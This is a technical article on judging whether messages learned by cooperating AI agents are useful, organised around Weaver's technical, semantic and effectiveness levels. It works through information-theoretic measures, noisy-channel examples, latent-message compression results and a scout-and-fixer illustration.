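# Judging Whether Learned Agent Messages Are Useful: Shannon and Weaver's Technical, Semantic and Effectiveness Levels

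## Weaver's three levels and how they apply to machine agents

In 1949 Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, published a classification of communication problems into three levels. The symbols may arrive damaged, the receiver may misinterpret them, or the receiver may understand them and still not act as the sender wished. Weaver was writing mostly about telephones, telegrams and pictures, but researchers now apply his classification to software agents, which are programs that observe something and choose actions. In many systems, these agents learn to send one another messages that no person wrote. The people who build such systems need to know whether the messages are useful. A high team score is not enough to show this, because the agents might have scored as well without the messages.

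Weaver set out the levels in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), an essay explaining the work of Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories to a wider audience. Shannon had published the mathematics in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), and the two texts then appeared together in Shannon and Weaver's book *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949). Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, warns against the common practice of treating them as one theory, because Shannon's theory covers the encoding, transmission and decoding of signals, while the questions about meaning and effect are Weaver's.

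### Why Shannon left meaning out

Shannon described a communication system as five parts in a row. An information source selects a message, a transmitter turns it into a signal, a channel carries the signal, a receiver turns the signal back into a message, and the message reaches its destination, a "person (or thing)". Noise may alter the signal on the way.

Shannon granted that messages often have meaning, but he held that these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." An engineer designing a telegraph line does not know which telegrams people will send, so the line has to work for every message someone might select. The design depends on how many possible messages there are and how probable each one is. Weaver compared the theory to a discreet telegraph clerk who pays no attention to whether a telegram is sad or joyous but has to be ready for whatever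 comes to the desk. He added that the engineering may still be relevant to meaning, a qualification readers tend to overlook.

### The three questions

Weaver put one question at each level.

- Level A (technical): how accurately do the symbols get from the sender to the receiver?
- Level B (semantic): once the symbols have arrived, how exactly do they express what the sender meant?
- Level C (effectiveness): how well does the meaning that the receiver takes from them "affect conduct in the desired way"?

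We judge Level A by comparing what went into the channel with what came out, and Level B by comparing the receiver's interpretation with the sender's intention. For Level B, Weaver asked only for a "satisfactorily close approximation" between the two. *A Theory of Semantic Communication* (Shao, Cao and Gündüz, 2022) gives two examples of how these levels differ. In the first, a farmer says that the apple looks good, and his grandchild hears every word but thinks he means a phone, so Level A succeeds and Level B fails. In the second, Bob says that Carol does not like carrots, and Ted passes this on to Alice as "Carol dislikes carrots", which changes the symbols but keeps the meaning.

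The carrots example also qualifies Weaver's claim about how the levels depend on each other. He argued that Levels B and C can use only the signal accuracy possible at Level A, so any limit at Level A applies to them too. He was right that a receiver cannot recover from a message what the channel has destroyed, but a message can lose its exact wording and still convey its meaning if the language has more than one way to express it.

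A difficulty specific to Level B is that a listener's claim to understand proves little, since he may not have understood the question. In Weaver's example, Mr. Y suspects that Mr. X does not follow him and asks, "Do you now understand me?" Mr. X replies that he certainly does. For readers who find this silly, Weaver repeated the exchange with the question in Polish and the answer in Japanese. A footnote gives the psychologist Karl Lashley's story of Krall, who owned supposedly mathematical horses. When a critic showed that the horses were reacting to movements of the trainer's head, Krall responded by asking them whether they could see such small movements, and they spelled out "No".

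Weaver's remedy was to build explanations from words that both parties have already tied to something they can do or observe, such as the word for "yes", which can be quickly tied down this way in any language. He thought this reduces the problem to a tolerable size but never removes it. An evaluator who asks a language model whether it understood another model's message is in Mr. Y's position.

Weaver conceded that Level C may seem narrow because it makes the receiver's conduct the point of all communication. But he argued that, if conduct is defined reasonably broadly, communication either affects it or has no discernible effect at all. He also noted that deciding which conduct is "desired" requires a value judgment, and by the end of the essay he suspected that the separation into levels was artificial. *Semantic Channel Theory* (2026), which develops a mathematics of Level B with multi-agent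 systems in view, still starts from Weaver's hierarchy and places Shannon's theory at Level A.

### Weaver's additions for Levels B and C

Weaver expected Shannon's diagram to need only minor additions to cover the higher levels. He sketched three but gave no formula for any of them.

Weaver proposed a "semantic receiver", a box between the ordinary receiver and the destination. The ordinary receiver turns the signal back into a message, and the semantic receiver decodes that message a second time, matching its meaning to what the audience can take in. He also proposed "semantic noise", meaning distortions of meaning that the source did not intend but that reach the destination, such as the farmer's ambiguous "apple".

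Weaver also proposed that a general theory would have to account for the capacity of the audience as well as the channel. Shannon had shown that errors are unavoidable when a sender pushes more information into a channel than it can carry. Weaver guessed that an overloaded audience similarly becomes confused in general, rather than absorbing what it can and losing only the rest.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, report what looks like a modern case of overload. They gave a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that reads and writes in tokens (words or word fragments), a complete table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries in a compressed notation and asked it to look one up. The model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly, although nothing was missing from the message. When Chu and Shen raised its allowance for reasoning from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it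 answered all 25. Three errors are not many, but the message was identical in both runs, so the limit lay in the receiver's processing and not in the channel. The test was too small to show whether overload leads to the general confusion that Weaver predicted.

Weaver wrote mainly about people, but he said that for some purposes one might define communication broadly enough to include the ways one mechanism affects another. His example was equipment that tracks an airplane and affects a guided missile chasing the plane.

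### A scout and a fixer

An invented example illustrates the levels. A machine has one of four equally likely faults. An agent called the scout can see which fault it is, but only a second agent, the fixer, can repair the machine, and the fixer cannot see the fault. The fixer has a wrench, which repairs faults 1 and 2, and a screwdriver, which repairs faults 3 and 4, and it may use only one of them. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the fixer uses the right tool and 0 otherwise. Without a message from the scout, either tool is right half the time, so the average reward is 0.5.

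The scout can send one of four symbols, a, b, c or d. The symbols have no meaning at first. The pair might come to use a fault code, which names the fault, or a tool code, which names only the tool.

| Fault | Right tool | Symbol in the fault code | Symbol in the tool code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrench | a | a |
| 2 | wrench | b | a |
| 3 | screwdriver | c | b |
| 4 | screwdriver | d | b |

With either code, a fixer that knows the code earns 1 every time.

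Suppose a scout using the fault code meets a fixer that learned the tool code. Every symbol arrives intact, so transmission is perfect at Level A. For fault 1 the scout sends a, and the fixer correctly picks the wrench. For fault 2 the scout sends b, which this fixer takes to mean the screwdriver, so it picks the wrong tool. It has never seen c or d, so it guesses for faults 3 and 4. The average reward is (1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.5, the same as the fixer would have earned with no message.

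### How agents come to have learned messages

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions and messages based on what it observes, and is usually a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy from numerical rewards instead of having a designer write it. As the agent tries different actions and messages, training adjusts the network to make the choices that led to reward more likely.

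Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set out conditions under which messages can arise in this way. Each agent sees only part of the situation. The agents can send messages over a channel, but these messages don't directly affect the world or the reward. The agents all share one reward, and nobody gives them a code in advance. Partial observation is essential, because a fixer that could see the fault would not need a scout.

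*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes a simple learning rule with urns that can be applied to the scout and the fixer. The scout has one urn for each fault, filled with balls marked a to d. The fixer has one urn for each symbol, filled with balls marked "wrench" and "screwdriver". When fault 2 occurs, the scout draws a ball from urn 2, say b, and sends that symbol. The fixer then draws from urn b. If it draws "wrench", both agents receive the reward, the scout adds another b to urn 2, and the fixer adds another "wrench" to urn b. Over many rounds, the agents draw the pairings that happened to work more and more often. The fault code and the tool code earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either one.

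Learning to communicate is harder than it is in the urn model. Foerster and colleagues point out that a sender gains nothing from a useful message unless the receiver also happens to interpret it correctly and act on it, and that a failed attempt makes the sender less likely to try that message again. One of their two methods eases this problem by having the agents exchange real numbers instead of discrete symbols during training, so that the receiver's error can flow back through the message and correct the sender's network directly. After training, the program rounds the numbers to symbols.

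Most such work assumed that every symbol arrives intact. *Effective Communications* (Tung, Kobus and colleagues, 2021) added noise to the channel and treated the problem as Weaver's Level C, where the goal is to raise the team's reward rather than to reproduce a message. In its main example, a guide watches a grid and directs a robot that cannot see it. (The paper calls the robot the scout, but it does the fixer's job.) Agents that learned jointly how to act and how to communicate did substantially better than agents for which the two problems were solved separately.

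Shannon's framework, as Abbaschian observes, assumes coding rules that are fixed and known at both ends. Agents that learn their messages start without such rules. This difference matters at Level B, because an evaluator cannot assume that training has given both ends the same rules.

### Discrete symbols, text and latent messages

Learned messages come in several forms. One is discrete symbols, such as the scout's a, b, c and d, which come from a fixed set and have no meaning before training. Researchers still use them. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025), a sender observes an item and sends a string of these symbols, and a receiver must pick out that item from a set that includes distractors.

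Agents built on LLMs usually exchange text. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these agents do not develop a code from scratch, because they already know the vocabulary of a human language from earlier training. This makes communication at Level B easier. Two agents that trained separately on invented symbols often cannot use each other's codes, whereas two language models both know English. But a shared language does not guarantee that an agent selects the right thing to say, or that the other agent uses it.

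A latent message consists of a model's internal numerical states instead of words. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen methods and sorts what they send into three main kinds. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token at the model's input. A hidden state is the list that a later layer produces for that token. A key-value cache, or KV cache, stores intermediate results for every token at every layer so that the model doesn't have to process the earlier text again. The receiving model uses these numbers directly in its own computation.

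Hidden states can hold more information than tokens. By Liu's figures, a single token can convey at most about 15 to 17 bits, while one hidden state has a raw capacity of more than 40,000. These figures are upper limits on what a message could hold, not measurements of what a receiver learns from it. People also cannot read messages made of hidden states. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) explains that some of the transmitted positions do not correspond to any token and exist only as lists of numbers.

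### Entropy and mutual information

A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives, regardless of their length or importance. In Weaver's example, a source can send either the whole King James Bible or the word "Yes". If the two are equally likely, the choice between them is one bit.

Shannon's entropy extends this to any set of possibilities. For a quantity X that takes each value x with probability p(x), the entropy in bits is

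H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The entropy H(X) measures how uncertain one is about X before learning its value. The four faults each have probability 1/4, so H(fault) = −4 × (1/4) × log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. Two yes-or-no questions would identify the fault.

Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty disappears when one learns something else:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains when we know Y. If X and Y are independent, knowing Y does not reduce the uncertainty about X, so the mutual information is zero.

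Under the fault code, the symbol leaves the fixer with no uncertainty about the fault, so the message carries 2 − 0 = 2 bits about it. Under the tool code, the symbol a leaves faults 1 and 2 equally likely, which is 1 bit of remaining uncertainty, and the same holds for b. That message carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit about the fault. But the fixer needs only 1 bit to know which of two equally likely tools to use, and both codes provide it. The fault code therefore carries twice as much information about the fault but earns no more. No message could give the fixer more than 2 bits about the fault, even if it were a hidden state that can hold many more.

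The opposite extreme is a message that never varies. Chu and Shen describe a case in which a customer orders one of two connectors. One agent knows which connector was ordered, another knows which was delivered, and all combinations are equally likely. If each agent reports its own estimate of the chance that the order was filled correctly, both always report 50%. These reports are perfectly accurate but carry zero bits of information, because they are the same in every case. If each agent had named the connector it knew about instead, both would have known immediately whether the order was correct.

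### An evaluator's questions

Level C combines two questions that must be separated in practice: whether the message changes the receiver's conduct, and whether that change is the desired one. For example, a fixer that has learned the tool code backwards reaches for the screwdriver whenever it receives "a". Its conduct depends entirely on the message, but it earns 0, which is worse than guessing.

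Success at one level is poor evidence of success at another, as three recent studies illustrate. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) trained agents that could not observe one another's situations. All the groups learned to coordinate perfectly, but in some groups the agents interpreted the signals differently, and those agents failed with new partners. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), a study of language models that exchange strings of numbers while playing games, argues that a sender's orderly messages count as communication only once the receiver's actions are shown to be sensitive to them. In *Draft-KV* (2026), a receiver given mismatched latent messages kept 93–96% of the accuracy it had with matched ones, so most of its score did not depend on getting the right message.

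| Level | The evaluator's question | What counts as evidence | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, technical | Do the symbols that arrive match the symbols sent? | A low error rate between sent and received symbols, on the channel and at the load that the agents will really face | A good team score, which the agents might reach without the message |
| B, semantic | Does the receiver take from the message what the sender put into it? | Messages that depend on what the sender observed, and a sender and receiver that connect each symbol with the same thing | Perfect delivery; the receiver's own assurance that it understood; perfect coordination with a familiar partner, as Kondylidis and colleagues found |
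| C, effectiveness: does conduct change? | Does the receiver act differently because of this message? | A shift in the receiver's actions when the evaluator replaces or removes the message and holds everything else fixed | Orderly, varied messages from the sender, as *When Numbers Start Talking* points out |
| C, effectiveness: is the change the desired one? | Does the receiver do better by the goal that the evaluator has set? | A higher reward with the real message than with a substitute that has the same form but lacks the relevant content | A change in conduct alone, as with the fixer that reads the code backwards; a high score that mismatched messages nearly equal, as in *Draft-KV* |

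## The technical level: how much of the message arrives

An evaluator starts at Level A because a fault there can look like a fault at either of the other levels. A fixer that picks the wrong tool may have misread the scout's symbol, or it may have received a different symbol from the one the scout sent. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator logs each symbol sent through the channel and each symbol received. The evaluator can compare them without knowing what the symbols mean, so the test works even on a code that no person designed.

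### What to measure

The symbol error rate is the share of symbols that arrive as a different symbol. It is easy to count for discrete messages, but not for lists of real numbers, because a noisy channel almost never reproduces them exactly. As Gündüz, Qin and colleagues point out in *Beyond Transmitting Bits* (2022), Shannon recognized that sending a continuous signal exactly would take infinite capacity, so some chosen margin of error has to be accepted. Evaluators therefore measure the distortion of such messages, for example as the average squared difference between the numbers sent and received. Chen and colleagues note that most early systems let agents exchange real numbers without accounting for the discrete, limited links of real networks, so good results from those systems are no evidence about Level A.

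Capacity is the most information that a channel can carry reliably per use. If X goes in and Y comes out,

C = max I(X;Y),

where the maximum is over all the ways of dividing use among the input symbols. Capacity is a property of the channel, and a learned code may use only part of it. To see how much variety the code has, the evaluator counts how often each symbol occurs, computes the entropy H of those frequencies, and takes 2^H. This quantity, the perplexity, is the effective number of symbols in use. The fault code has a perplexity of 4 and the tool code has a perplexity of 2. Talli, Pase and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Communication with Dynamic Feature Compression*, report 54.97 for a learned codebook of 64 entries, which is 5.78 bits out of a possible 6. Their encoder was using nearly its whole vocabulary, though that alone doesn't show that the receiver needed it.

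Delay is the time from sending to arrival. *Exploring Task-oriented Communication in Multi-agent System* (He, 2022) argues that error rate and latency together don't show whether the receiver's information is fresh. A common remedy is to record the age of information, the time since the receiver last got an update. If the machine develops a new, unrelated fault at every step and the scout's symbols arrive one step late, the fixer can only guess the current fault, even though every symbol is correct.

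Messages that were never sent need to be counted separately from messages the channel lost, because some agents learn when to stay silent. *Learning Agent Communication under Limited Bandwidth by Message Pruning* (2019) trained a gate that opens only when a message is likely to help the team. The receiver gets nothing in either case, but only a lost message is a Level A failure. For truncated messages, the evaluator compares the length sent with the length received.

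The last measurement is message size. A message chosen from K possible symbols takes log₂ K bits, or fewer on average if some symbols are much more common than others. *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication* (2019) uses this fact to turn a bandwidth limit into a limit on the entropy of the messages. Text messages are naturally measured in tokens, and latent messages in bytes.

### A noisy channel for the scout and the fixer

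Suppose the scout uses the fault code, and noise replaces each symbol with probability 0.1. The three wrong symbols are equally likely, so each has probability 1/30. The information that gets through is the 2 bits sent minus the uncertainty that the noise adds:

I = 2 − [0.9 log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂ 30] = 2 − (0.137 + 0.491) ≈ 1.37 bits

The fixer's error rate is lower than the symbol error rate. For fault 1 the scout sends a, which arrives intact 90% of the time. Another 3.3% of the time it arrives as b, and the fixer also picks the wrench for b. The fixer therefore picks the right tool 93.3% of the time, so its error rate is 6.7% rather than 10%.

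How much noise reduces task performance depends on which symbols it confuses. The table compares three kinds of noise with the same symbol error rate.

| What the noise does | Symbol error rate | Bits delivered | Right tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns any symbol into any other | 10% | 1.37 | 93.3% |
| Swaps a with b, and c with d | 10% | 1.53 | 100% |
| Swaps a with c, and b with d | 10% | 1.53 | 90% |

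The third channel delivers more information than the first but produces worse repairs, because each of its errors changes the tool.

In the first row, 1.37 bits arrive and the fixer needs only 1 bit to choose a tool. It still makes errors because capacity describes what is possible over long runs of symbols. The scout could make errors arbitrarily rare by saving up many faults and encoding them together, but the machines would stay broken in the meantime. With one symbol per fault, no code can do better than 93.3% on this channel.

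### Learning to act and to communicate together

Agents usually have to act after one short message. One response is to train them on the noisy channel, so that they learn how to act and how to signal at the same time. *Learning-Based Physical Layer Communications for Multi-agent Collaboration* (2018) tried this with two agents that each knew only their own position, and compared it with adding a standard error-correcting code to agents that had learned only how to act. Tung and colleagues developed the approach further in 2021.

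They treated the channel as part of the environment. At each step, an agent's policy takes the agent's observation and the channel's output, and returns an action and a signal to send.

In Tung and colleagues' guide-and-robot task, the robot must reach a treasure on the grid. It can move one or two squares in any of eight directions, so there are 16 possible moves, which take 4 bits to encode. The team loses 1 point per step and gains 10 on reaching the treasure. The guide can use the channel seven times per step, or ten in some runs. Tung and colleagues tested three channels: one that flips each bit with a fixed probability, one that adds random Gaussian noise to each signal, and one that adds occasional bursts of stronger noise, such as a nearby transmitter might cause.

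For comparison, they trained an agent to find the treasure without any channel, then sent its chosen moves using a Hamming code, a standard code that adds three check bits to four data bits and can repair any single flipped bit. But if each bit flips with probability 0.2, two or more of the seven bits flip 42% of the time, and the decoder then always outputs the wrong move.

The jointly trained pair reached the treasure in fewer steps on all three channels, and its advantage was larger with bursts than with plain Gaussian noise. In one run the robot made nearly the right move even after two or three bits had flipped. Tung and colleagues also gave similar moves similar codewords by hand, which helped the separate design, but it still performed worse than the jointly trained pair.

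On the bit-flipping channel, though, neither pair did as well as a planner that always took the shortest path and encoded its moves with the same Hamming code. Tung and colleagues say this is because good policies are difficult to learn, especially when the channel is noisy. Their result favors joint learning over separate learning, but a designer who already has an optimal planner may do better with a standard code.

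They also ran a pure Level A test, in which the receiver only had to reproduce a block of bits sent over the Gaussian channel. The learned codes beat the Hamming code by 1.24, 2.58 or 3.70 decibels on average, depending on the training algorithm. A gain of 3.70 decibels is a factor of about 2.3. Encoding and decoding took about 13% longer.

Capacity predicted reward poorly. Letting the guide send any real number instead of only +1 or −1 increased reward most when the noise was strong, even though the two kinds of signal then have almost the same capacity. The difference in capacity grows as the noise weakens.

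### Why separate design can lose performance

Engineers normally design compression and error correction separately, and Shannon proved that under certain conditions this loses nothing. Suppose a receiver needs R(D) bits per source symbol to rebuild the source within distortion D, and the sender handles r source symbols per channel use. Delivery within D is possible if r·R(D) is below the channel's capacity C and impossible if it is above. In *Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Gündüz, Wigger and colleagues (2024) explain that this result assumes unlimited message length and generally fails once several users share a channel. Distortion in this result is also an average over symbols, whereas for agents the harm from an error depends on what the receiver does next.

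Short messages are costly even with one sender and one receiver. For k source symbols sent over n channel uses, Kostina and Verdú (2012), in *Lossy joint source-channel coding in the finite blocklength regime*, found that the best joint code satisfies approximately

nC − kR(d) ≈ √(nV + k𝒱(d)) · Q⁻¹(ε)

The left side is the capacity the system must keep in reserve. V and 𝒱(d) describe how variable the channel and the source are, and Q⁻¹(ε) grows as the tolerated failure rate ε shrinks. The reserve grows only with the square root of the length, so a message four times as long needs half as much reserve per symbol. Kostina and Verdú showed that joint design performs considerably better than separate design at finite lengths.

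Joint design makes Level A harder to evaluate. With the Hamming code, each move corresponds to 8 of the 128 bit patterns the robot might receive. The learned codes in Tung and colleagues' experiments divided the patterns very unevenly, so a flipped bit might or might not change the move. An evaluator can still count flipped bits, but has to check separately how many of them change what the receiver does. Testing several noise levels is also worthwhile, because a conventional digital code can fail abruptly when the channel gets worse than its designers expected.

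### Compression under a bit budget

A sender that can send only a few bits has to leave something out even if the channel is perfect. *Task-Effective Compression of Observations for the Centralized Control of a Multi-agent System* (Mostaani, Vu and colleagues, 2023) gives one symbol to all observations that call for the same best action, as the tool code does when it merges faults 1 and 2. The paper proves that this compression loses no reward if the sender sees the whole situation and has at least one symbol for each possible joint action. In its test, three agents on an 8-by-8 grid, each with five possible moves, had to reach a goal square at the same moment. Describing all three positions takes 18 bits, but naming one of the 125 joint actions takes just under 7.

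When each agent sees only its own position, the proof no longer applies. For this case, Mostaani and colleagues let each agent send a central controller one of only three symbols, about 1.6 bits instead of 6. The agents still came close to the best possible reward when the controller used the last three rounds of messages. This saved bandwidth but required more computation by the controller.

Talli and colleagues show most directly that what is best for one level may be bad for another. In their simulation, a camera films a pole balanced on a cart and sends compressed pictures to a robot that pushes the cart left or right. At each step the sender chooses how finely to encode the picture, using up to 48 bits, or sends nothing. They trained the sender for three goals: rebuilding the picture accurately (their version of Level A), estimating the positions and speeds of the cart and pole (Level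 B), and keeping the pole up (Level C).

The sender trained for Level C achieved almost perfect control with less than half the average bit rate that a fixed level of compression needed, though its pictures were worse. The sender trained for Level B gave the best estimates of position and speed but the worst control. The Level A sender used more bits when the cart was moving fast and the picture was changing quickly, even if the right push was obvious, while the Level C sender used more when it was unclear which way the robot should push. At very low bit rates, however, a fixed level of compression did slightly better than the Level C sender if the robot had been retrained for it.

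Work since 2025 has mostly supported the idea that what a message leaves out matters more than how much it leaves out. Duan (2025), in *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that simply making messages shorter consistently hurt coordination, but a learned encoder matched or beat the comparison methods with 67–83% fewer numbers per message. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), agents trained with fixed lossy compression of their messages did worse as the compression increased but still learned their tasks.

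Percentages need a clear baseline. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, report a 181.8% improvement in performance and a 71.4% cut in bandwidth, but the two figures have different baselines. The performance improvement is over agents that do not communicate. Those agents use no bandwidth, so the bandwidth cut must be relative to some other system.

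Some tasks do not require an exact message. *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (2026) considers a controller that guides a distant actor over a limited link. If the controller's policy chooses among several actions at random, the actor needs only an action drawn with the right probabilities, which takes fewer bits to send than a precise instruction. An evaluator would then compare how often each action occurs at the two ends, because a single mismatch does not show that communication failed.

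### Text and latent messages between language models

Language models usually exchange text over networks that detect and repair errors, so wrong characters are rarely the problem. But a sender may reach its output limit mid-sentence, and the software around a receiver may cut or drop messages to fit its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. The evaluator should therefore compare the tokens sent with the tokens in the receiver's input when it acts, and note which part is missing. Losing the last 5% of a message can be serious if the conclusion comes at the end.

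The receiver may also make little use of a complete message when there is too much other text around it. Counting tokens won't detect this, but the evaluator can test for it by running the receiver again with the same message and less surrounding text. If performance improves, the message had arrived and the problem was in how the receiver used it, as when Chu and Shen's model misread a complete table.

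Research on latent messages suggests that extra context sometimes does harm. In *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay*, Li, An and Du (2026) arranged four copies of a small language model in a chain, each passing its KV cache to the next. They ranked the positions in each agent's prompt by how much attention the agent's own reasoning had paid to them, and deleted all but the top ones. They then extracted from the deleted values what the remaining values could not express, and added a summary of it back. The agents passed on 9.9–20.2% of their prompt states, but all of the states from their reasoning.

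The table gives percent accuracy for the full cache, one compressed version with the summary added back, and a version that drops almost all of the prompt states.

| Benchmark | Full cache | Compressed | Almost no prompt states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.98 | 87.52 | 82.21 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.89 | 52.22 | 53.33 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 43.33 | 46.67 | 47.78 |
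| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.26 | 34.01 | 29.78 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 61.67 | 61.44 | 57.22 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 91.98 | 90.78 | 85.70 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 87.03 | 85.75 | 79.72 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 58.20 | 59.70 | 61.73 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 68.90 | 68.29 | 64.63 |

This compressed version beat the full cache on three benchmarks, and another version beat it on HumanEval+ with 69.11%, so at least one compressed version did better on four of the nine benchmarks. These gains are small. Each AIME exam has 30 problems, so 3.3 points is one problem. The largest loss, on GPQA, was more than 5 points. Li and colleagues suggest that deletion removes distracting material in programming tasks but destroys evidence in factual ones, though they did not test this explanation directly.

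Deleting so much did little damage partly because every agent in the chain received the question again as ordinary text, so many of the deleted states described something the receiver already had. The compressed caches were 4.7 times smaller, but the last agent wrote about 10% more tokens and the whole process took about 5% longer. Both versions ran inside a single program, where moving a large cache takes almost no time. Agents on separate machines would gain more from the smaller messages.

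*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) compresses latent messages through training rather than deletion. A separate model learns to write much shorter messages that make the receiver behave as it would with the full ones. The receiver stays fixed, so any change in its behavior must come from the message, which makes evaluation easier.

### What Level A implies for Levels B and C

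Passing at Level A rules out one explanation for poor results, but it isn't evidence of success at the other levels, as the example of the scout and fixer with mismatched codes showed.

A failure at Level A limits what the receiver can learn. On the first noisy channel, the fixer can get at most 1.37 bits about the fault from the symbol, however well it interprets that symbol. If the symbol that arrives is statistically independent of the one sent, the limit is zero, and any success must come from something other than the message. In less extreme cases, the error rate is a poor measure of the harm, as the channels with equal error rates showed.

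The evaluator can measure the harm directly by running the trained agents twice on the same cases, once with the real channel and once with perfect delivery. Tung and colleagues recommend the score with a perfect link as a more useful upper bound than capacity. For the scout and the fixer, noise lowers the reward from 1 to 0.933, a loss of 0.067. If the score barely changes between runs, a better channel will not help, and the evaluator should look for the problem at Levels B and C.

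Better delivery can even lower the score. A fixer that reads the fault code backwards scores 0.067 on the noisy channel, because a transmission error occasionally leads it to the right tool, but it scores 0 when delivery is perfect.

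## The semantic level: how much information a message carries

A scout that sends random symbols over a perfect channel would pass every test at Level A, although its messages carry no information about the machine. At Level B, the evaluator so first checks whether the messages depend on anything the sender has observed or done. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, call this dependence positive signalling.

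Let M be the messages that an agent sends during an episode, O its observations and A its actions. The agent shows positive signalling if M is statistically dependent on O or on A, which is the same as saying that

I(M;O) > 0 or I(M;A) > 0

Lowe and colleagues admit that this definition is loose and that most agents meet it to some degree, so evaluators measure how strong the dependence is.

### Collecting pairs and shuffling them

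The procedure is the same for any kind of message:

1. Choose a variable X that the message might be about, such as something the sender observed, an action it took earlier or an action it is about to take.
2. Run the trained agents on many cases, and log each message sent together with the value of X.
3. Estimate the dependence between the two.
4. Shuffle the values of X among the messages and estimate again. After many shuffles, check that the real estimate is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones.

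Shuffling is necessary because unrelated things can look related in a small sample. Suppose an evaluator logs only four repairs, one for each fault, and the scout sends random symbols. About 9% of the time, all four symbols are different. Each symbol then goes with exactly one fault, so the estimate is 2 bits, the highest possible. But this is still true after any shuffle, so every shuffled estimate is also 2 bits, and the evaluator can see that the original estimate is no evidence that the symbols are related to the faults.

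Larger samples reduce this error but don't remove it. Lowe and colleagues had pairs of agents exchange messages before acting in a simple game, and measured how much each message revealed about its sender's next action. With eight possible actions and 1,000 test games, random messages appeared to carry about 0.02 bits, while the learned messages carried about 0.78 bits.

### Mutual information

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply the formula for mutual information to a message M and the sender's situation X:

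I(M;X) = H(M) − H(M|X)

H(M) is high when the sender uses many different messages, and H(M|X) is low when the situation determines which one it sends. A sender scores well if its messages vary between situations but can be predicted from the situation.

The table applies several measures to five ways the scout might choose symbols. In the synonym code, the scout picks a or b at random for the wrench and c or d at random for the screwdriver. The last column gives the reward with a fixer that has learned to respond as well as possible.

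| What the scout sends | H(M) | H(M given fault) | Bits about the fault | Bits about the tool | Context independence (tools) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault code | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tool code | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Synonym code | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A random symbol | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

Again, the fault code's extra bit of information about the fault does not increase the reward. Information about the tool predicts the reward much better than information about the fault, because the fixer has to choose a tool. In real tasks, the evaluator rarely knows exactly what the receiver needs.

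Trained agents often settle on something like the tool code. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019), a sender saw an 8-bit number, and a receiver that saw only some of the bits had to output the whole number. If the receiver already had k bits, the message had to carry at least 8 − k bits and could carry up to 8. In the runs that succeeded, the messages stayed close to the minimum whenever the receiver lacked at least one bit. Ranking codes by how much information they carry about the whole number would have put these codes last.

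The tendency may not be universal. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* varied the settings of a similar game over hundreds of runs and found only a limited correlation between entropy and task success.

Mutual information is also less useful as a test if the agents were trained to increase it. Eccles and colleagues rewarded senders for positive signalling to get them to start using the channel. They warned that most policies that maximize this reward do badly at the task, since much of what a sender knows is irrelevant to it.

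### Speaker consistency

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced speaker consistency to measure how closely an agent's messages match its own actions. In one of their games, agents clean a river so that apples will grow. An agent that always sends the same symbol while cleaning, and never otherwise, would score high. Lowe and colleagues compute it as the mutual information between a message m and the sender's next action a:

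SC = Σ P(a,m) log₂ [P(a,m) / (P(a)P(m))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of actions and messages.

Published scores are hard to compare because researchers scale them differently. Jaques and colleagues use a score from 0 to 1 that combines the uncertainty about actions given messages with the uncertainty about messages given actions. *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures* (2020) divides the mutual information by the average of the entropies H(M) and H(A). *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) divides it by the smaller entropy, which is the maximum possible mutual information.

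Suppose the scout uses the fault code and also fetches the right tool itself. Its messages have an entropy of 2 bits, its actions have an entropy of 1 bit, and the messages carry 1 bit about the actions. This behavior scores 1 bit unscaled, 1/1.5 = 0.67 when divided by the average of the two entropies, or 1/1 = 1 when divided by the smaller one.

A low speaker consistency score doesn't show that a message is uninformative. The scout in the original example only signals, so it scores zero even when its messages identify every fault. An agent that always takes the same action also scores zero, whatever it sends. Lowe and colleagues' version covers only the next action, so it can miss a message about what the agent will do three steps later.

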